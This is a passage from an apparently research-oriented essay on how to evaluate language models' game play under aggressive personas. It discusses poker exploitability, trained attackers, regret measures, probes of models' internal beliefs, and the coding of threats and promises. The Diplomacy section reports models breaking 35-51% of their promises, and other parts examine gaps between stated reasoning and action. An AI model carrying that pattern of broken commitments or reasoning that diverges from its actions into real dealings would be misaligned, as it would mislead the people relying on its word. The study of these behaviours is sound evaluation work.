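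Začiragić and colleagues compared how often two players bluffed, and how often their bluffs succeeded, in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with one private card each and one shared card, which they expanded to a full deck. One player used CFR, and the other used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the payoffs of its own games. The CFR player bluffed more often, but about the same share of each player's bluffs succeeded. The CFR player hadn't trained long enough to reach an equilibrium, so neither its bluffing rate nor its success rate is an equilibrium benchmark.

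These tools make it practical to measure a persona's exploitability in a small game. Kuhn poker has only 12 situations in which a player must choose. An experimenter can put a model in each of them several hundred times under a ruthless prompt and again under a neutral one, record how often it bets, calls or folds, and compute the best response to each set of frequencies. Both prompts need the same number of samples, because the computed best response also exploits chance imbalances in the sample. With few samples, this tends to make any policy look more exploitable than it is.

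### Attackers that learn

In bigger games, an exact best response to a language model is infeasible to compute, but an experimenter can train an attacker against the model. If the model's policy is fixed, the attacker faces a one-player problem in which the model is part of the environment. The attacker can use search, simulating many continuations of a hand and choosing the move that does best on average, or it can use reinforcement learning.

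Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that standard tree search, the method behind the strongest chess and Go programs, can't minimize exploitability in games like poker. Tree search can help find an opponent's flaws, but its own play may be exploitable, so it doesn't supply the equilibrium reference.

The amount the attacker wins above its seat's equilibrium value is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more. In Kuhn poker, suppose the attacker calls the constant bettor with a king but folds queens and jacks. The bettor loses 2 chips when the attacker holds a king and wins 1 otherwise, so it breaks even on average. That is better than the −1/18 that equilibrium play averages from the same seat, so an experimenter who relied on this attacker would miss that the policy's exploitability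 is 5/18.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested Solly, a program they had trained to play Liar's Poker, against an attacker trained to beat it. Each player holds a few hidden digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all the players' hands. "Four 2s" means at least four 2s. The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. After everyone else has challenged, the bidder may accept the challenge or, one time only, raise the bid. If the final bid is right, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent. If it is wrong, the bidder pays each opponent one unit. The tests used small versions of the game, such as one in which each player holds three digits from 1 to 3.

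They froze Solly at a point in its training and let a small neural network, the attacker, play against it for a million steps and learn from its wins and losses. They trained a separate attacker for each seat and switched off its random experimentation before measuring its winnings. The results below are from two-player games at a dollar a hand, with 1,000 hands against each opponent.

| Opponent | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
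|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $19 ± $3 |
| OpenAI o3 | $9 ± $3 |
| Trained attacker | −$12 ± $3 |

Solly beat both language models but still had a flaw worth at least about 12 cents a hand, assuming neither seat had an advantage in this sample. Matches against people would probably not have revealed it. Solly lost $4 per 100 hands to elite human players, but they played only 100 hands, and the margin of error was $10.

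The table also gives lower bounds on the language models' exploitability, because the best possible attacker would win at least as much from them as Solly did. GPT-4.1 was exploitable by at least about 19 cents a hand and o3 by at least 9. Both models bid by estimating probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. An attacker trained specifically against them might well have won more than Solly.

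In the three-player version, attackers won about 1 unit a round from an early Solly and about 0.25 from later ones, out of a possible 2. Solly might have improved, or its weaknesses might have become harder for the same kind of attacker to find. Dewey and colleagues tried an attacker network with layers four times as large, and it won no more. This makes it less likely that the attacker was too weak, though a different training method could still find weaknesses that this one missed.

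The three-player score is also not exploitability in the strict sense. With three or more players, an equilibrium policy does not guarantee its payoff, because two opponents who both change their play can leave the third player worse off. Solly played the three-player version against pairs of elite humans and made a second bid in roughly 33% of hands, often as a bluff, while each human did so in about 8%. It won 0.17 units a round, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too uncertain to show whether the extra bluffing helped.

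### Playing a near-equilibrium opponent

Another approach is to have a model play against a strong program that approximates equilibrium play and measure how much the model loses. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) does this for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, shares five more with the opponent, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. The reference program, GTO Wizard AI, played 5,000 hands against each language model.

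Poker results depend heavily on luck. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and a single hand in this test could swing by 200. Provost and colleagues therefore used a luck adjustment called AIVAT, which estimates how much each chance event changed the result and subtracts that amount.

Kuhn poker shows how to adjust scores for the luck of the deal. In one of its equilibria, the first player averages −1 chip with a jack, −1/3 with a queen and 7/6 with a king, for an overall average of −1/18. Being dealt a king is therefore worth 7/6 + 1/18 = 11/9 chips more than the average deal. A player who gets a king and wins 1 chip receives an adjusted score of 1 − 11/9 = −2/9, which is slightly below the overall average because the player won less than the 7/6 expected with a king. Similar corrections add 17/18 to every hand with a jack and 5/18 to every hand with a queen. Over many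 deals the corrections cancel out, so the adjusted score has the same long-run average as the raw score, but it varies much less.

AIVAT also makes this kind of correction for shared cards and for the random choices of a program whose policy is known. Poor estimates of the cards' value make the score noisier but don't bias it. According to Provost and colleagues, AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

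| Player | Luck-adjusted result, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.1 ± 26.2 |
| Plays at random | −284.9 ± 30.0 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 ± 4.3 |

Going all-in on every hand, which is about the most ruthless way to play poker, lost nearly six times as much as folding every hand. Grok 4 did about as well as a player who always folds.

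These losses are again only lower bounds on exploitability. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it wins chips from moves that equilibrium play would never make, but not from reasonable moves made too often or too rarely. The Kuhn maniac and nit show how loose such a bound can be, since both break even against an equilibrium player but lose a quarter of a chip per hand to a best response. Provost and colleagues suspect that language models have many such flaws. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised before the shared cards only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold to those re-raises.

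A near-equilibrium opponent is still useful for comparing two prompts, because it stays the same. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave models expert advice chosen to fit each hand, such as which starting cards to play and how much pressure justifies a fold. Against GTO Wizard AI, GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 20.4 to 8.0. The advice came with software that described the cards accurately and ruled out poor actions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the gain. The result still suggests how much instructions can help when they contain information about how to play, and a persona prompt that tells a model to be merciless contains very little of it.

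### Aggressive moves and winnings

If ruthless play earned more, the most aggressive models should win the most when language models play one another. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play two-player Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair. To reduce the effect of luck, the models played every sequence of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. The table shows six of the ten models. "Opened" means raising when first to act, and "re-raised" means answering such a raise with a bigger one.

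| Model | Hands opened | Re-raised | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | 35.4% | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 56.7% | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.7% | 12.3% | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.8% | 6.0% | −15.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.8% | 31.1% | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.3% | 18.3% | −94.9 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 opened almost equally often, but their results differed by 122 big blinds per 100 hands. Across all ten models, the correlation between opening and winning is almost exactly zero. Without GPT-5 mini, it is about 0.66, largely because the cautious Gemini 3 Pro lost money. Folding too much loses money in two-player poker, so some aggression is correct play, but it doesn't help a model that plays the rest of the hand badly.

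Grok 4's profit also came largely from weak opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Claude Opus 4.5 earned less than Grok 4 in this field, yet it lost only about a third as much against GTO Wizard AI. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and amounts of chips, but the results are what one would expect if Grok 4's style worked mainly on players who couldn't punish it.

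Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) put seven models at one table for 1,000 hands in *Poker Arena*. Grok 4 was again the most aggressive, with 3.34 bets and raises per call, and finished second, gaining $3,705. Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.46 bets and raises per call and gained $15,730. Kimi K2, the most passive at 0.69, lost $12,558. Only Opus 4.6's gain and Kimi K2's loss are clearly different from zero, so Grok 4's second place could be luck.

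Some evidence favours aggression. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues) had models write poker programs instead of playing themselves. The best models' programs tended to be balanced or aggressive, while those of lower-ranked models played more defensively. An aggressive player can also beat one whose decisions are closer to equilibrium. *POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Llama model on the recommendations of equilibrium-finding software. The Llama model matched the software's move and bet size in 78% of test situations, compared with 54% for GPT-4, but lost to GPT-4 by 22 big blinds per 100 hands over 1,000 hands. GPT-4 bet too much and the Llama model folded too much, and both errors helped GPT-4.

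A less exploitable policy can still lose to a more exploitable one, because exploitability ranks policies by their worst case. Zhuang and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. One player always plays rock, and the other plays rock half the time and scissors half the time. The second player's exploitability is 0.5 per round and the first's is 1, but the second loses half a point per round to the first on average.

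All of these poker experiments compare different models rather than one model under different personas. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 differ in how well they read cards, do arithmetic and guess what an opponent holds, and any of these differences could explain their results. In *Game Arena*, every model received the same instructions to maximize its average winnings and to play close to equilibrium unless an opponent had a weakness. The results therefore show that an observer can't infer winnings from aggressive moves, but they don't show how Grok 4's winnings would change if a prompt made it more or less aggressive. Having Grok 4 replay the same deals against the same opponents under a second prompt would test that.

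### What exploitability leaves out

Exploitability does not measure how much a player wins from weak opponents. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player wins 0.144 chips per hand against an opponent who always folds to a bet, while a player who always bets wins 1. A ruthless persona could therefore raise both a model's exploitability and its earnings if most of its opponents fold too easily.

Murgoci and colleagues built an agent to earn this kind of profit. It keeps a record of earlier hands against the same opponent and adjusts its play. Against eight flawed scripts in Leduc hold'em, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.54 when the record was hidden from it and about 0.41 for an equilibrium policy. The agent also nearly broke even against an equilibrium player, which they take as a sign that it gave up little safety. This is weak evidence, because the maniac also breaks even against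 equilibrium. Training an attacker against the agent would be a better test.

It makes sense for a persona test to report both exploitability and payoff against a realistic set of opponents. If the ruthless prompt raises both, the model is scoring more against weak opponents at the risk of losing more to strong ones. If it raises only exploitability, the model is playing worse with no gain in payoff.

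Exploitability loses much of its meaning outside zero-sum games. In poker, an opponent gains by making you lose, so the worst case is a realistic threat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent who hurts you most always defects, even when cooperating would earn them more. A policy designed for this worst case would never cooperate.

Researchers can measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium by how much each player could gain from changing only their own policy. But a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean worse play. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, two constant defectors are at equilibrium and earn 10 points each. Two Tit-for-Tat players earn 30 each, but they aren't at equilibrium because either could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round.

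A game may also have several equilibria with very different payoffs. If a Prisoner's Dilemma has a 10% chance of ending after every round, two players who always defect are at equilibrium and can expect 10 points each. Two players who use Grim Trigger are also at equilibrium and can expect 30 each. A model could therefore match an equilibrium and still earn only a third of the available points. This also complicates equilibrium analysis of negotiators.

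## Regret and the scoring of single decisions

Exploitability works poorly in mixed-motive games, where the worst possible opponent is usually unrealistic. Regret compares what a player earned with what it could have earned by choosing differently. This doesn't require a worst-case opponent, so regret makes sense in any game, but it is hard to decide how the opponent would have responded to the other choice.

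### Two formulas

External regret assumes that the opponent would have made exactly the same moves. Over a match of T rounds, it is

R = max_a Σ u(a, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)

Here a_t is the player's move in round t, b_t is the opponent's, and u is the player's payoff from a pair of moves. Both sums run over all T rounds. max_a selects the single action that would have earned the most against the opponent's moves if repeated in every round.

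This is a fair comparison when nothing the player does affects the other side. A shopkeeper who didn't stock umbrellas can add up the sales lost on rainy days, since the stock had no effect on the weather. But opponents in a game usually react. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that external regret then describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to the moves the player really made while the player secretly makes different ones. They proposed policy regret instead:

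P = max_π′ V(π′, σ) − V(π, σ)

V is again the average payoff against an opponent with policy σ, now totaled over the whole match. The opponent now reacts to the alternative policy π′ according to σ. Against a scripted opponent, policy regret is the gap between a player's score and the score of the best response.

### A ruthless player with no regret

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects against Tit-for-Tat gets 14 points, because Tit-for-Tat cooperates once and then defects nine times. Cooperating every round against those same ten moves would have earned 3 points in the first round and nothing afterward. Defecting every round was the better fixed choice, so external regret is 14 − 14 = 0.

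The best response to Tit-for-Tat earns 32 points, so policy regret is 32 − 14 = 18. (Arora, Dekel and Tewari mostly compare a player only with alternatives that repeat one action throughout. The best of those is constant cooperation, which earns 30 and gives a policy regret of 16.)

| Player facing Tit-for-Tat | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 14 | 0 | 18 |
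| Always cooperates | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Cooperates nine times, then defects | 32 | 18 | 0 |

External regret makes the lowest-scoring player look perfect. It also assigns the best player 18 points of regret, because Tit-for-Tat cooperated with that player in all ten rounds, and defecting against ten cooperative moves would have earned 50 points. No player could have earned those 50 points, since Tit-for-Tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

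The same thing happens against any opponent in this game. Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 1 point more if the opponent defects. Each cooperative move therefore adds 1 or 2 points to external regret, and a player who always defects has zero regret, however much retaliation this provokes. GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's tests, would come close to a perfect score. An experimenter who judged personas by external regret would conclude that the ideal persona for the Prisoner's Dilemma never cooperates.

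A ruthless player can have zero external regret and still be responsible for its own losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an extreme case in which an algorithm finds an action the opponent always punishes as hard as possible and keeps repeating it. Its regret stops growing because every alternative would have done just as badly in the rounds that followed. They write that this algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad," where the competitors are the alternative actions.

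In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved that in some settings no player can keep both external regret and policy regret low. In their example, a player whose previous two moves were the same gets half a point for repeating that move and a full point for switching. If the previous two moves differ, the player gets nothing. Sticking to one action earns half a point a round, which is the most a player can sustain. But switching just once, in any round, would have earned a full point in that round, so external regret grows by half a point each round.

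They also found a condition under which the conflict disappears. Suppose both players use learning methods that keep external regret low, and a change in the opponent's last few moves barely affects what either does next. Then both also have low policy regret, at least against alternatives that change only a player's recent moves. Tit-for-Tat doesn't meet this condition, since a single defection reverses its next move. Low regret on both measures still doesn't guarantee a good payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners end up defecting nearly all the time and earn about 1 point a round, a third of what steady cooperation would bring.

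External regret remains tempting because anyone can compute it from a transcript and the payoff table. Policy regret requires knowing the opponent's policy or being able to replay the match. This is easy if the opponent is a script. If it is a language model, an experimenter can rerun the match with a few alternative policies and compare the average payoffs. This gives a rough lower bound on policy regret, because an untested policy might do better.

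A player cannot always avoid policy regret by learning during the match. Some opponents punish a first move forever, as Grim Trigger does with a defection, and by the time the player has learned this, it is too late. Opponents with short memories are more forgiving, and for these Arora, Dekel and Tewari suggest holding each action for several rounds before judging it. After a spell of cooperation with Tit-for-Tat, one defection earns 5 points, which looks better than the 3 from cooperating. Five defections in a row earn 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9, compared with 15 for five more rounds of cooperation, because the longer trial includes the retaliation.

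### Regret in language models

A "no-regret" player's external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to several language models, including GPT-4. The models made repeated choices, learning after each round the loss every option would have brought, and played repeated games with one another. Their regret often grew slowly enough to qualify, but Park and colleagues also found simple cases in which GPT-4 failed. They proposed training models directly to lower their regret, which doesn't require labels for the right choice, and this helped in the cases where models had failed.

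That work is now mainly of historical interest. It uses external regret, so a model that defected in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma would easily score well.

Later work applies regret to individual decisions. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate about 5,000 expert poker decisions, each with a written explanation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward or penalize each decision according to regrets from CFR, the algorithm that finds near-equilibrium poker policies. The trained model reasoned more fluently and sounded more like an expert, but it still couldn't play accurately. A model played much better when it could consult poker-solving software during the game. The first result suggests that judging a persona by its transcript is risky, because even training aimed at the moves can improve the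 talk more than the play.

### Scoring each decision against a belief

Because a player can win a hand despite a bad decision or lose despite a good one, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored every decision separately in *Instrumenting Failure*. They had three fairly small open models (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo-12B) each play five zero-sum games with hidden information. The games were two small poker games (Kuhn and Leduc), Liar's Dice with one die each, a bidding game called Goofspiel, and a tiny version of Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces.

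Each model faced four opponents: one that always bets, one trained by reinforcement learning, one that plays a near-equilibrium policy, and one meant to play the best response to that policy. The best-response opponent worked as intended in only three of the games. In the main runs, the models had no memory of earlier hands and always gave their most likely reply. They played 10,000 hands against each opponent in each game and made nearly 1.2 million decisions in total.

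At each decision, the model first chose a move. Kingston and colleagues then asked it, in a separate call, how likely each possible hidden card, die or position was. This call included the same information about the game but not the chosen move. A program compared the stated belief with the equilibrium posterior, which is the correct set of probabilities if the opponent plays the equilibrium policy. It also worked out which moves were best responses to the stated belief, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the hand, and checked whether the model had chosen one of them.

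In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose a model playing first checks a queen and the opponent bets. An equilibrium opponent bets every king and one jack in three, so the equilibrium posterior is 75% king and 25% jack. If the model's stated belief is 50% for each card, its belief error is 0.25, the amount of probability it would have to move from one card to the other. Given that belief, calling breaks even on average and folding loses a chip, so calling is the best response and folding is inconsistent. A model that folds with a stated belief of 90% king is consistent, although its belief is also wrong.

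A random move will sometimes match a stated belief. With two options and one best response, it does so half the time, so any consistency score should be reported with the rate expected by chance.

| Model | Average belief error | Probability on a best response to the stated belief | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.528 | 0.376 |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.431 | 0.375 |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.390 | 0.361 |

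All three models scored far below the 1.0 that full consistency would give, and OLMo barely beat chance. The models' beliefs were also poor. A player who always gave the initial odds would have had an average error of only 0.17 to 0.18, partly because those odds are often right at the start of a hand. At later decisions, when the models could have learned from the opponent's moves, their error was about 0.42, roughly the same as that player's would have been.

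The scoring is biased against players who adapt to weak opponents. Against the opponent who always bets, a bet reveals nothing, so a player with a queen should believe that a jack and a king are equally likely. A model that stated 50% for each would be right, but the program would record an error of 0.25. A move that exploits a weak opponent can also count as a mistake. A persona that was good at spotting and exploiting weakness might therefore look worse on these measures while earning more.

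### Moves that never change

Agreement between move and belief means little if the model makes the same move regardless of its cards. Kingston and colleagues checked for this in every combination of model, game and opponent. In 38 combinations, the equilibrium policy's most likely move differed across the situations the model saw. The model's move never varied in 10 of these, always responded to the situation in 8, and was in between in the other 20. Nine of the 10 combinations where the move never varied were poker, including every match OLMo played in Kuhn and every match Mistral played in Leduc.

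A ruthless persona could easily make a model's bets match its stated beliefs even if the beliefs did not influence the bets. For example, a model told never to back down might bet with every card and also tend to state beliefs that favour betting. With the combinations in which moves mostly did not depend on the situation excluded, Qwen's logged moves matched its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often.

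The unchanging moves were sensitive to the test setup. When Kingston and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.2, making replies slightly random, OLMo's moves in Kuhn always responded to the situation. Across all games, the number of combinations with an unchanging move fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50. These totals include cases where the equilibrium policy's preferred move doesn't vary either. An earlier version of the prompt had also given quite different results for OLMo and Mistral. The belief scores hardly changed with temperature, so they are probably more dependable. Anyone comparing personas by how their moves respond to the cards should repeat the test at a second temperature.

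Bad scores don't necessarily mean large losses. In Kuhn poker at temperature 0, OLMo ignored its card, yet 83% of its moves were within 0.01 points of the best available move against equilibrium play. For Qwen, which did respond to its card, the figure was 78%. Many Kuhn decisions are ties at equilibrium. For example, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses one chip on average whether they call or fold. But these values assume an opponent who doesn't adapt, and one who does could easily exploit a player who makes the same move with every card.

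Kingston and colleagues also compared the value of each move with that of the best available move, a form of regret for single decisions. The results cover 180 combinations of model, game, opponent and memory setting (three settings were used), all at temperature 0. The models clearly did better than a random player in 100 combinations and clearly worse in 39.

### Reading beliefs from inside the model

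A model's internal activity might also contain more accurate information than its answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested this on three larger open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. It used probes, simple formulas trained to predict a hidden fact about the game from a model's activity just before the model chooses a move. The models were also asked for the same facts in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts tested, including the opponent's strategy and an opponent's hidden card.

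Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models could have earned more by acting on the probe's estimate of the opponent's behavior. They ran 1,000 matrix games with two actions and random payoffs, in which the opponent chose between its actions at a fixed rate that the model had to infer from past rounds. For each game, they computed the best response to the probe's estimate of that rate and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own policy. The best response would have earned more in about 95% of games. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have captured 96.2% of the rest. The models also fell short of the best responses to the beliefs they stated in words.

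The 95% figure counts every gain, however small, so it doesn't show that models usually favor the wrong action. A model that gives the right action a 90% chance still gains by raising that to 100%. The general conclusion did hold when Sobotka and colleagues considered only each model's most likely action. Beliefs about the opponent also matter less in these games than one might expect, because in about half of all games with random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that picks the wrong action in such a game has failed to compare numbers in its prompt, regardless of its beliefs.

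It is also unclear how much the probe adds in this test. The rate at which the opponent chooses each action is close to that action's share of past rounds, and a simple formula applied to the match history predicted the rate nearly as well as the probe did. The result therefore shows that the models earned less than a player would have by counting the opponent's moves and calculating the best action from those counts. This conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of what the models believed.

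Part of the problem was that Llama preferred certain letters. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. Reordering the actions didn't remove the preference, so it came from the letter rather than the position. Other models prefer certain positions. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on rock-paper-scissors. The models correctly stated that equilibrium play gives each option a one-in-three chance, but they didn't play that way. When meaningless labels replaced the usual names, o1 favoured the first option and DeepSeek-V3 the middle one. An experimenter who always lists the aggressive move first could mistake a position preference for ruthlessness.

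Sobotka and colleagues then tried to change the models' beliefs directly by pushing their internal activity toward a particular belief about the opponent's strategy. The models' play moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed their play much more but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

The gap is smaller in at least one newer model. Sobotka and colleagues ran the payoff test on GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, using its stated beliefs because they had no access to its internal activity. Acting on those beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. They didn't run this test on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, but both showed little of the preference for particular letters. More capable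 models may well have closed the gap in games this simple, so it would now be more useful to test whether it reopens in harder ones.

### From reasoning to conclusion to action

When a model writes out its reasoning before it moves, an experimenter can look for the step where it goes wrong. Lin and colleagues found what they call a "knowing-doing gap" in poker. In one hand, the small model Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a three and a ten were weak cards and that it should fold, but then it raised. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate how well actions matched reasoning in 20 traces from each of five models in two poker games. The models' average ratings ranged from 1.53 to 1.88 out of 2.

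Those ratings are fairly high. Every model scored better on agreement between its reasoning and its actions than on getting the facts of the hand right or reasoning from sound principles. Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.53 for agreement in Leduc poker but only 0.18 for factual accuracy.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, reaches a similar view by asking separately whether a model's conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches its conclusion. Three models played four-handed Texas hold'em, and some prompts required them to state their decision on a separate line before the move. Wang compared two programs for identifying the conclusion. One searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", and the other read only the decision line.

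| Model | Mismatch when searching the reasoning | Mismatch when reading the decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 0.0% |

The models almost always took the action they had chosen in their reasoning. The phrase search found so many mismatches because reasoning tends to mention several options ("I could call here, but raising is stronger"), and the search often picked the wrong one. Searching a ruthless persona's monologue for its intentions is prone to the same error.

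To examine the earlier step, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write down its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its choice at each of 791 decisions. Equity is roughly the chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the share of the pot after the call that a player must put in to call, so calling 10 chips into a pot of 30 gives 10/40, or 0.25. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

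In one hand, the model estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It correctly computed the threshold for raising as 0.30, then said that 0.42 was not significantly above 0.30, and called. In 65% of the errors that Wang could interpret, the model likewise made reasonable estimates and stated the rule correctly, then broke it. Bad equity estimates caused 19%, and the other 16% were close decisions. In 97% of the rule-breaking errors, the rule required a raise and the model did something more passive.

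These are errors in following a crude rule. When nobody has bet, calling is free and the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning, which no sensible player would do. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore have been good poker judgment, and Wang's figures don't show how many chips the model lost through them. The finding that the model broke a rule it had just written down still stands, though only for Claude Haiku 4.5.

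In the same experiment, Wang told one player at each table to adopt a "tight-aggressive" persona, which means playing few hands but betting strongly with them. Compared with a plain prompt, this raised agreement with the reference rule from 53.1% to 55.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 55.9% to 60.4% for Gemini, and lowered it from 60.0% to 58.8% for DeepSeek. With at most a few hundred decisions per prompt, none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from chance.

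Another prompt gave the models a decision rule, but agreement was no higher, at 49% to 55%. Wang concludes that the models know the rule but have difficulty applying it. Two features of the prompt weaken this conclusion. It told models to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference usually required a raise, so a model could follow the rule by calling and still be marked wrong. It also didn't let the models write out any calculations.

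### What a mismatch can mean

A move depends on the player's goals as well as its beliefs, and the same move can fit many combinations of the two. So when a model's move contradicts its stated belief, that isn't enough evidence to conclude that the model actually believes something else.

A single move reveals little, as calling a bet with the queen in Kuhn poker shows. If the opponent has the king with probability p, calling earns 2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p chips on average and folding earns −1, so calling is better whenever p is below 3/4. A call from a player who cares only about chips therefore shows only that the player believes p is at most 3/4. If the player might also care about something else, the call doesn't show even that. For example, a model playing a fearless gambler might call while fully expecting to see a king, because folding would be out of character.

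Suppose instead that a model states 50% and folds. It may have ignored its belief. It may have acted on a different estimate from the one it reported, which is plausible because the probes of Sobotka and colleagues were usually more accurate than the models' own answers. It may have chosen the folding option because of its label. At a temperature above zero, it may have given two different answers to much the same question.

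The questions may also differ more than the experimenter intended. Kingston and colleagues told the model that its opponent was unexploitable when they asked for its belief, but not when they asked for its move. The belief prompt also gave step-by-step instructions for updating the probabilities. They consider this difference in framing the main alternative explanation for their low consistency scores, and describe the result as an inconsistency in behaviour rather than a finding about internal beliefs. Probes can find information in a model's activity, but that doesn't show that the model used it to choose a move.

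Some of these explanations can be tested. An experimenter can describe the opponent the same way in both prompts, swap the labels, and sample each answer many times. The experimenter can also change the payoffs while keeping the story the same, which helps to tell goal pursuit from imitation. If the model's stated belief stays the same and its move changes as it should under the new payoffs, the model is probably weighing its options.

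When comparing personas, the cause of a mismatch between a model's stated beliefs and its play matters less than whether the mismatch grows. If a ruthless prompt leaves the stated beliefs unchanged but makes the model call with hands it rates as losing, the prompt has changed how the model plays without improving its reading of the game. Whether that costs money depends on the opponent, who may fold too often and reward it. These beliefs are ones the model reports privately to an experimenter, with nothing to gain by misstating them. When a model breaks a promise to an opponent, its plan may have depended on the mismatch.

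## Coding threats, bluffs and broken promises

A game's transcript records both a broken promise and the move that broke it, and the rules determine what each side earned. Researchers can sort messages into categories such as threats, bluffs and promises, which social scientists call "coding", and compare each message with what happened next. Comparing them can show whether a persona that threatens more also carries out its threats, and whether opponents give in. Showing that the threats raised a player's payoff is harder, because players choose when to make them.

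### From a message to a payoff

Coding begins with written definitions. "Tells the recipient that the sender will do harm unless the recipient does something" is a better category than "aggressive", which two readers will apply differently. A person or program then labels every message, and a second labeller independently codes a sample to check that the definitions are applied consistently. Finally, the experimenter links each message to the sender's and recipient's next moves, and those moves to payoffs.

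*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) checked whether language models kept their promises in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers fight over 34 supply centers. Players negotiate in messages and then submit their orders at the same time, and nothing binds them to what they said. The study tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o searched France's messages for promises, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them.

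The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. They broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, which are easier to keep. The judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Language models often write support orders that the game rejects, so some of the broken support promises may have been failed attempts to help.

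Betrayal wasn't associated with success. On the same study's benchmark, which combines survival, territory and early victory, Kimi K2 scored 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

Many coding schemes describe only the messages. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate Diplomacy negotiations on six measures. One is whether a player leans toward peace or conflict, which could reflect only tone. Two others, how often players accept proposals and whether the proposals benefit both sides, are more useful for studying payoff.

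### Word lists, judges and agreement

The simplest way to label messages is with a word list. Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, had 15 models play 54 two-player war games on a small grid, where each player sees only the area around its own units and buildings. Most matches ended when one side saved up 25 units of uranium and launched a nuclear bomb. The models sent 1,804 free-form messages. A program labelled a message as a threat or boast if it contained any of 15 strings, such as "crush", "launch" or "you will".

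Rerunning the program produces the same labels, including the same mistakes. It counts "I will not launch" as a threat. It also counts "we are controlling the center", because "controlling" contains "roll", which is on its list of strings. It misses the threat in "It would be a shame if something happened to your mines".

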